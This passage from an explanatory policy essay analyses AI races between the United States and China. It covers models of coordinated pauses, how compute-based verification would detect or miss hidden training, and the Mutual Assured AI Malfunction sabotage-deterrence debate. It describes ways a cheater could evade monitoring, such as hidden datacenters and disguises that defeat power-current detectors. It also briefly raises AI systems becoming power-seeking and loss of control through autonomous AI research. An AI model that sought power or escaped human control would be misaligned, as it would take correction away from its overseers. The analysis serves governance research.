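where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, a little over three more years of research raises the chance of a safe AI from 50 to 90 percent. Both states would gain from that, but neither can get it by waiting alone.

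*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI takeoff in which a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36, reducing a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan fitted the model to two such probabilities from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it illustrates how a pause could work but doesn't estimate how much one would help.

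Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the most advanced system has run ahead of safety, so the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, even if its rival keeps working. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and G the yearly rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race together. Starting level with safety, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least

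(1 − g)G.

With g at 0.5 and G at 20 percent, that is 10 percent a year. But a firm may still gain by breaking away from a pace that suits both. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria in a middle range, and only keeping pace is when the danger is high. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A large enough shared danger would deter a state that believed these results, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. The conclusions differ because Tan's states make one final decision about deployment, while these firms can stop early and start again.

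### Observations that would tell the models apart

Tan sees the race speeding up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction, as a sign that the United States and China are in the suicide region. But governments would also have raced if they thought the risk was small, or if they feared it but did not trust each other, so the fact that they are racing can't show which explanation is right.

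A better test would be a leader that had good evidence its rival was years from being able to deploy. Tan predicts that such a leader would stop and work on safety, because it would no longer fear being second. If it kept racing at full speed, it either wanted the prize for its own sake or did not believe in the danger, and reassuring it about its rival would not help. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a wide lead might pause even while the laggard raced. A single case of a state doing so would be strong evidence against Tan's assumption that a lone pause is pointless.

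A serious but survivable AI accident would be another test, because it would raise each government's estimate of the damage a disaster could do. According to Roussel and colleagues, that should move evenly matched rivals toward a trust problem and eventually toward a pause. Tan expects little change, or even a faster race if each side concludes that the other is the careless one. It would be a bad sign if officials blamed a rival's low standards in the following months, especially if they used this to argue for finishing first.

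Public support for slowing down is less informative, because each side would like the other to slow down in both a trust problem and a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing the development of frontier AI, and that other company leaders, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. The difference would appear once each side could reliably confirm that the other had stopped. That would be enough for both to stay stopped in a trust problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state that knew its rival had stopped would see its best chance to race, and only a penalty could hold it back.

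## Finding out what each side can see and verify

A penalty deters a state only if the state expects to be caught in time. Without good information, rivals can't tell a peaceful state from a cheating one.

### How likely detection has to be

Let G be what a party gains from a violation that nobody detects, and L what it loses if its rivals catch it, both measured against complying. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The party does better to comply when

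p ≥ G / (G + L).

For example, if G is 1 and L is 4, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. If the prize is a decisive strategic advantage and G rises to 16, the chance has to be 80 percent. A larger penalty would also work, unless the state expects a victory that nobody can punish.

So detection has to come before the violation pays off. Breakout time is the time a cheater needs to turn a secret violation into a lasting advantage. If monitoring has a chance m of noticing the violation in any one month, and breakout takes n months, then

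p = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With a 20 percent monthly chance of detecting a violation, monitoring catches 74 percent of six-month violations but only 36 percent of two-month ones. If G and L are equal, the condition requires 50 percent, so the same monitoring deters a six-month violation but not a two-month one. Catching 74 percent of two-month violations would require a monthly chance of 49 percent. Faster AI progress can therefore make existing monitoring inadequate by shortening the time a violation takes.

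Governments also need time to react. If confirming an alarm takes a month and agreeing on a response takes another, a six-month violation must be detected in its first four months for the response to come before it ends. The chance of detecting it in time falls to 59 percent, and for a two-month violation it is zero. Even 59 percent is optimistic, because it treats each month's chance of detection as independent, and a project that stayed hidden in January is probably well hidden in February too.

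### Attacks on suspicion

Fearon's model of preventive war takes a state's rise as given, but states often choose to arm. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied that choice and found that the outcome depends on whether a rival can see it. If the rival can see it perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

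Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret project. The government would lose 10 units of value if a real project finished, and 1 if it attacked, which would stop the project. It should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of a project is above 10 percent. Now suppose that monitoring has found nothing. If the project would have taken six months, and monitoring would have caught it 74 percent of the time, the chance falls to 6 percent and the government holds back. If the project would have taken two months, the chance falls only to 14 percent and the government attacks, even though there is an 86 percent chance that the rival has no project.

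A government needs less evidence to justify an attack that has a lower cost. At a cost of 3, the threshold would be 30 percent, and the government would hold back even without monitoring. Open war between nuclear powers could do more damage than anything a project threatened, so no degree of suspicion would justify it. The problem is more serious for covert sabotage, which has a lower cost, especially if the victim has trouble proving who did it.

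### Why the watched side may refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why an innocent state often doesn't want to be monitored, despite the dangers of secrecy. Monitoring has to show enough to assure the rival that nobody is cheating, but not so much that the rival could use what it learns to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns its layout.

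Their model puts the first requirement precisely. A state can spend k on a round of secret arming that succeeds with probability λ. Let W be the benefit of ending up armed instead of being punished, S the value that a deal saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict, and τ the chance that the rival's own intelligence notices a round that fails. With a discount factor of δ, a deal without inspections is possible only if

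δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k.

The left side is the most that the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. With δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W = 5, and a 10 percent chance of success per round, intelligence has to detect about 10 percent of failed rounds. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, that share rises to 56 percent. As the technology speeds up, the same breakout problem therefore pushes both sides toward inspections. But inspections have to meet the second requirement, that access must not improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war so much that it would break the deal and attack.

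Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases that make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit capital ships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor for itself.

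The trade-off could be severe for AI. A rival could also use a register of every large computing cluster's location to choose targets. Some proposals would move all advanced chips into a few monitored facilities, making them easier to watch and switch off. But a country with its critical assets in a few places also needs more confidence in its rival before it can hold back.

The obstacle may sometimes ease. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

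### Checking the datacenters that a state declares

Most research on verifying AI agreements focuses on tracking computing power, because large AI projects need thousands of specialized chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a verifier has to confirm: that declared models came from the declared data and code, that test results on those models are genuine, that all the computing at known sites is accounted for, and that no other large sites exist.

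A sensible cheater would break whichever part of the agreement is hardest to verify. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at hidden ones, the cheater would use a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of being caught. Better inspection of declared sites would not change that. Small violations spread over several parts of the agreement could be even harder to catch.

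Accounting for the computing at a known site is mostly arithmetic. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips can supply 72 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 60 million, the missing 12 million would be enough to run about 16,700 chips on something else all month. To check that the declared work is real, a verifier can rerun randomly chosen pieces of it on computers that both sides have secured. If 5 percent of a training record were fake, rerunning 50 pieces would expose at least one fake 92 percent of the time. Measurement error limits the chip-hour count, because a 5 percent margin could still hide 5,000 chips running all month.

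Sensors could narrow the margin. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and answering queries) so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson also summarizes earlier 2026 tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, who trained their detectors on examples of forbidden work. Those detectors reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against one disguise absent from their training.

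This is an impressive result for a sensor that needs no access to the operator's software. But the experiment used one chip running a small model, and no operator was adjusting its disguises to beat the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, and a dishonest recording can make it fail without warning. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is excellent for one chip. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

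Network taps would reveal more, because they record the data that passes between chips. But each side would suspect a tap built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

Security features built into the chips could leave the smallest margin of error. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant log of its work, or measure how much computing it had done. In the strongest designs, known as hardware-enabled guarantees, it would refuse to run forbidden work. But Baker and colleagues point out that both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that insecure chips already in use might need replacing. A mechanism that lets a chip refuse work can also be used to switch the chip off, so an attacker who gained control of it could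 disable a rival's whole AI sector. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would help against misuse by one government but not against a flaw in the mechanism.

### Finding the ones it hides

Verification is weakest at hidden sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and examine where enforcement would fail first as violations require less computing. They expect that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would remain workable. Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machinery they depend on, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Finding chips already in circulation is much harder.

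The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site of 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container.

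These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on what an agreement forbids. The proposed limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, and the chance that monitoring with a 20 percent monthly detection rate would catch it first. It assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at a third of its capacity.

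| Forbidden training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 5 weeks, 23 percent | 3.5 days, 3 percent |
| 10²⁷ operations | 9.5 years, almost certain | 11 months, 92 percent |

A limit that looks stricter is harder to enforce. Monitoring would probably catch an attempt to train a model far larger than the agreement allows, but a state could secretly break a low limit before anyone finished analyzing the satellite pictures.

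### People and intelligence

It is easier to hide machines than to hide what several hundred employees know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking whether a country is doing forbidden research, and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at secret projects. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy these rewards and add asylum for the whistleblower's family. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has yet done so.

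Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of protection. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden project, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 66 percent. But all three often depend on an insider willing to talk, so they may fail together when a project is small and its staff are loyal.

Automating AI research makes secret projects harder to detect. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough to watch. If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it, and its AI researchers would be easy to copy and hard to find. However, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

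### What is ready now

The methods that are ready tend to be the ones that prove least.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Where each chip went | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible if chipmakers cooperate |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing | Feasible with existing technology |
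| Satellites and power records | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Unknown, and hard to show to others | In use |
| Inspectors on site | Equipment, records and staff | Sites that nobody has identified | Has precedents, needs an agreement |
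| Current and power sensors | Undeclared training at a known site | Uses within the margin of error | Early tests |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic matches declared work | Hidden sites | In research |
| Metering and guarantees inside chips | What each chip did | Older chips without the features | In research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, proof of what a training run involved and off-switches, are still in research and development. Some will probably take years, because even a finished design has to go into new chips and those chips have to replace the old ones.

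Location checks could come sooner. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends these checks for enforcing American export controls, along with short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips. This would be a useful trial for a wider agreement, although an importer that depends on American chips has more reason to cooperate than a rival that makes its own.

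*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the study, describes the ideal scheme as one that shows one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Such a scheme would try to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A sensor that measures electrical current might help, since it can detect training without revealing the model. It does less for the other half of the trade-off, because inspectors would still know where the sensor is installed.

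### Progress that leaves little to see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips is a poor guide to a rival's progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, and outsiders can't photograph them. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which had needed much less computing than comparable American models. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Spying hard enough to keep up would raise tension, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the work behind it.

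The essay describes two kinds of error. A government might see its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. Making the alarm more sensitive makes the second error less likely but the first more likely, as with the warning systems Schelling described.

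Scher supplies the best evidence for this argument. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is too few for anyone to detect. Such innovations shorten breakout time without additional chips. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a forbidden capability every year, the 11-month project in the earlier table would take under six months if started a year later and under three if started two years later. The chance of catching it would fall from 92 percent to 72 and then to 47, even if monitoring stayed the same.

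Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and several of the most important ones help only at that scale, so a state that wanted to be sure of a breakthrough would still have to do a large training run. DeepSeek surprised people by catching up cheaply, but catching up is easier than pulling ahead. The difficulty of observing a rival's progress is therefore a strong objection to plans that depend on measuring its exact position, but a weaker one to plans that only need to detect a huge training run.

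### Hurrying through the fog, or marking the weapons

In a collection with colleagues, Kreps suggests that if ambiguity can't be removed, racing faster could shorten it. She sees the long uncertain period before AGI as the main danger and compares it to 1945 to 1962, when poor information contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She assumes moderate visibility, which would come from published test results, energy use and the size of computing clusters.

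Whether a faster race would be safer depends on how much danger the speed adds. Suppose ambiguity carries a 3 percent risk of war each year, or 37 percent over 15 years. Cutting the period to five years lowers the total to 14 percent, but only if the yearly risk stays the same. If haste raises the yearly risk above about 9 percent, the shorter race is more dangerous. Faster progress also shortens breakout time, so the yearly risk would very likely rise. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is closer, hurrying shortens the ambiguous period by less.

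Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, doubt that states can control AI through inspections at all. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike and intertwined that checking one exposes the other. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examined a country's leading AI models might learn about its economy, intelligence services and armed forces.

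One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinctive hardware or keep them on separate networks. The precedent is the long-range missile, which looked like a space launcher in the 1960s. By the 1970s, the superpowers were putting missiles in remote underground silos while space agencies kept launching from the surface, so outsiders could tell them apart. Companies would join to sell to governments and to avoid being shut out of markets, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

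A state that wanted to deceive its rivals would leave out the watermark. A mark shows that a system is military, but the absence of one does not prove that it is civilian without inspections, which the paper considers impossible. The paper also states that the proposal works only if a secret lead is short and brings limited benefits, and if reaching AGI first does not let one state eliminate its adversaries. Under the inspection condition, the cartel works when G is small. It could reduce everyday suspicion about drones and missiles, but it offers little if both sides believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

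### Signs that the test is failing

The most direct sign is a growing number of AI chips that nobody can account for. The number matters more than the share. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles while 5 percent remains unaccounted for, twice as many chips are available to a secret project, which probably also needs less computing than before.

If a model performs better than its declared computing can explain, the cause could be a hidden datacenter or a better algorithm, and a rival would have trouble telling which. Either way, estimates of breakout time based on counting chips are out of date. Regular testing of declared models could reveal such jumps in performance, but not in models that a state keeps secret.

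A halt in publication can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A group of well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing and left their employers without taking visible new jobs would deserve similar attention, though this is weaker evidence than it used to be because companies now keep so much of their research secret.

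The hardest sign to interpret is a state starting to restrict inspectors. Under a working agreement, nuclear inspectors can sensibly treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. But Iraq, which had no weapons program to find, refused access because it feared the people asking for it. Before treating a refusal as proof of cheating, a government should ask what its own inspectors could do with what they would see.

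## Deciding whether threats of sabotage can hold rivals back

Monitoring lets a government see what its rival is doing but does not stop it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on threats of sabotage to hold rivals back. A standing threat is itself coercion, so even a successful MAIM regime would fall short of full non-interference. It could still prevent attacks if rivals believed the threat and would rather back down than test it.

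### The prediction and the recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in March 2025 that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They expect no great power to stand by while a rival either gains the means to dominate it or loses control of a dangerous system. Frontier AI depends on huge datacenters that a capable state can find and damage. Responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

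A standoff based on threats of sabotage could easily go wrong, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends measures to steady it. Governments would tell each other beforehand what steps they would take as a conflict escalated, so that nobody mistook a limited act for the start of a war. Companies would build datacenters far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, partly done by AI, would show what the datacenters were doing, and neither side would harden its projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible.

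The same three writers were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, saying that the world "may soon enter" this situation. The difference matters because a plan that describes existing incentives needs much less political support than one that governments must first adopt. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal mixes a prediction with a recommendation, and a defender of MAIM conceded in a reply that the paper could have been clearer.

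Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the two separately. The prediction needs three things to be true. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. It must then act to prevent this, delaying American AI by at least six months. And the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts these at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, which gives a 25 percent chance that MAIM will come about. (The same reasoning applies if the two countries swap roles.)

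These are one analyst's guesses, but each of the three conditions would have to be about 80 percent likely for MAIM to have even odds of working. The estimate may be somewhat low, though, because Delaney's second condition requires actual attacks. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, and China never had to act, MAIM would have worked but the second condition would still have failed.

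The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong. Delaney compares a sabotage campaign that ends in nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that nobody interrupts. Suppose, for illustration, that a future with controlled superintelligence is worth 100, no matter who shares in it, and that nuclear war and an AI disaster are worth 0. If a slowdown would raise the chance of keeping control from 60 to 80 percent, MAIM is the better choice as long as it adds less than a 25 percent chance of nuclear war. If a slowdown would raise the chance only from 75 to 80 percent, the limit is about 6 percent.

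Racing also carries a risk of war, so only the extra risk from MAIM should count against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, could not determine whether racing or MAIM is more likely to end in nuclear escalation. They also worry that governments in a long standoff would train their AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which might make those systems more inclined to seek power. They firmly recommend cooperation but leave open whether anyone should pursue deterrence.

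### When a threat is worth carrying out

Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, L the loss it would avert, e the chance that it leads to war, and W the cost of that war. A government has reason to carry out its threat when

s × L > e × W.

If a state would lose 100 by losing its independence and 150 in a war, and sabotage has a 20 percent chance of escalating to war, the expected loss from escalation is 30. The threat of sabotage is then credible if sabotage has a 40 percent chance of success, but not if it has a 25 percent chance. This assumes that the rival's project would certainly end the state's independence. If the project has only a 70 percent chance of doing so, the expected loss from leaving it alone falls to 70, and sabotage needs a 43 percent chance of success.

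The test can give different answers for different rungs of the ladder. The figures below are again illustrations.

| Response | Chance of war | Success needed | Success expected | Worth carrying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 percent | 3 percent | 15 percent | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | 20 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent | Yes |
| Strikes on datacenters | 60 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent | No |

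A state in this position would carry out the two milder threats but would be bluffing about the most severe one. A rival that worked this out could protect itself against the first two and ignore the third.

Even a credible threat may not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let G be what the racing state would gain by winning, K the cost of the equipment it would lose to sabotage, and H the value of holding back. It gives way when

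s > (G − H) / (G + K).

With G at 100 and K at 10, sabotage has to be 91 percent likely to succeed if holding back is worth nothing because the rival would take the lead. If the rival also stops, making holding back worth 60, 36 percent is enough. The threat therefore depends heavily on the rival's promise to stop as well. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would also accept limits on its own, which would make it easier for the United States to back down. A state that sabotaged its rival while speeding up its own work would give the rival little reason to stop.

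### Red lines that nobody crosses all at once

AI improves gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney fear that a state could advance in steps so small that its rival never found the right moment to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, makes a related objection. When developers make a model better at programming, it will probably also get better at AI research, and they often cannot predict by how much. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance.

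Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response. If states can't make the line clear in words, the first mild acts of sabotage can show where it is.

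Ambiguity works in the power grid case, where the response is unclear but the event that would prompt it is obvious. It is harder to tell when recursion begins, because humans may stop contributing to AI research without anyone announcing it.

Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky, because the project may become harder to stop. Suppose that the expected loss from war due to sabotage stays at 30 throughout, and that the loss from domination is still 100.

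| Stage of the rival's project | Chance it leads to domination | Chance sabotage works | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25 percent | 80 percent | 20 |
| Middle | 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 |
| Late | 75 percent | 35 percent | 26 |
| Nearly finished | 100 percent | 20 percent | 20 |

Sabotage is not worth 30 at any stage, even though it would have been if the government had known at the start how the project would end. A clear red line in the early stage could help only if the government had some other reason to enforce it, such as its reputation for carrying out threats. Mild sabotage avoids some of this problem because it costs less, but it also achieves less.

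### Hardened projects and short delays

MAIM assumes that AI projects will stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is realistic for now, since the largest datacenters are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow a project down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the vulnerability will last, because a state-backed project could have much stronger security and use many AI systems to find and repair its own flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a mistaken belief about what one datacenter was doing could bring two nuclear powers close to war.

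In the earlier table, that would leave a state with only the response that was not worth carrying out. So MAIM requires governments to leave their most valuable technology exposed, which they will be reluctant to do. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even want AI companies to stop short of the highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Weaker security would let rivals see more and make missiles less necessary, but it would presumably also help thieves, who would not be bound by any escalation ladder.

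Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's hostile intentions as confirmed if it hardened its project against sabotage, refused transparency and ignored milder attacks. Others could then consider stronger measures. But hardening is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a state that expects sabotage has good reason to protect itself whether or not it wants dominance. Punishing it for doing so would recreate the security dilemma.

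Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, according to MIRI, and operators can contain an attack before it reaches most of their computers. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. This pattern matches Root's single-round model, though Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

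The value of a delay depends on how far behind the saboteur is. Suppose the harm from a rival's lead is proportional to the length of that lead, and the rival is six months ahead, roughly the American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025. A six-month delay would then remove all the harm, and sabotage would need a 30 percent chance of success to be worth the risk. A three-month delay would remove half the harm, so sabotage would need a 60 percent chance. For a state two years behind, a six-month delay would remove only a quarter of the harm, and sabotage would not be worth the risk even if it were certain to work.

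Sabotage that only delays a rival can still protect a close competitor, which just needs time to catch up. This helps answer the objection that delay cannot stop superintelligence, but it doesn't help a state that is far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM is therefore most likely to stabilize a rivalry between near equals, where the danger of domination is also smallest.

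Even then, the effect would wear off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a standoff until a state could pass the current frontier without a giant datacenter. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, but hope it will hold for some years while states build an agreement they can verify.

### The risk that sabotage starts a war

A state can deter sabotage as well as carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Delaney adds that China seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was not nuclear, which would make escalation to that level especially dangerous.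 Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia and attacks on the basis of poor information.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from racing for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. If nobody had proposed a ladder, frightened governments would still be tempted to sabotage their rivals, and would do it with less warning. In the credibility test, if the race already carries a 10 percent chance of war and sabotage would raise it to 20, only the extra 10 points count against sabotage. The expected loss from sabotage then falls from 30 to 15, and a 15 percent chance of success is enough to justify it. This makes the threat more credible, but it also means that a government that already expects war needs less confidence of success before attacking.

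They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That comparison looked better in September 2025 than it does now, because further strikes seem to have achieved little, even against a state without nuclear weapons.

Proponents of MAIM argue that it does not depend on the victim knowing who sabotaged it, because the risk of failure is discouraging whoever causes it. That is true of the damage, but they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A state cannot learn much from what looks like an ordinary equipment failure, or from an attack that it blames on somebody else. A saboteur could claim responsibility in private, which would make the warning clearer but raise the risk of retaliation.

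Governments today also see sabotage of a rival's civilian industry as far outside normal peacetime behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and they argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it. A government that saw its datacenters as ordinary businesses would take a warning as unprovoked aggression.

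### Races won before anyone can respond

Sabotage works only if the rival's project is detected in time, so its overall chance of success depends on the chance of detection. Suppose an attack on a known project has an even chance of working. With the 20 percent monthly detection rate used earlier, monitors would notice a six-month breakout 74 percent of the time, giving sabotage a 37 percent overall chance of success, which passes the 30 percent test. They would notice a two-month breakout only 36 percent of the time, which lowers the overall chance to 18 percent. Any time needed to decide on a response would lower both overall chances.

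Abecassis argues that recursion might happen too quickly for a state to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody can yet check who is right, and MAIM's credibility depends on the answer. AI Frontiers raised the separate problem that outsiders may not see algorithmic progress at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line until it can tell whether the project has crossed it, and it needs the inspections to tell. It could instead threaten something visible, such as assets with no direct connection to dangerous AI, but this would amount to blackmail, and the victim would have good reason to resist.

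Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires, both of which inspectors could see. Governments would then be deterring advanced AI development altogether and would have to postpone many of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for an earlier line, since they say transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins. The disagreement is mostly about how much progress to allow before the threat applies. Abecassis's position is stronger if recursion takes weeks, but postponing those benefits is hard to justify if it takes years.

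### Alternatives that rely less on threats

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a state can discourage attacks on its own AI projects. It can protect them so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking, such as transparency or shared technology. Retaliation is the least useful of these against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

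*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND proposal, recommends that the United States protect itself rather than try to win or slow the AI race. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. The proposal is inspired by the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

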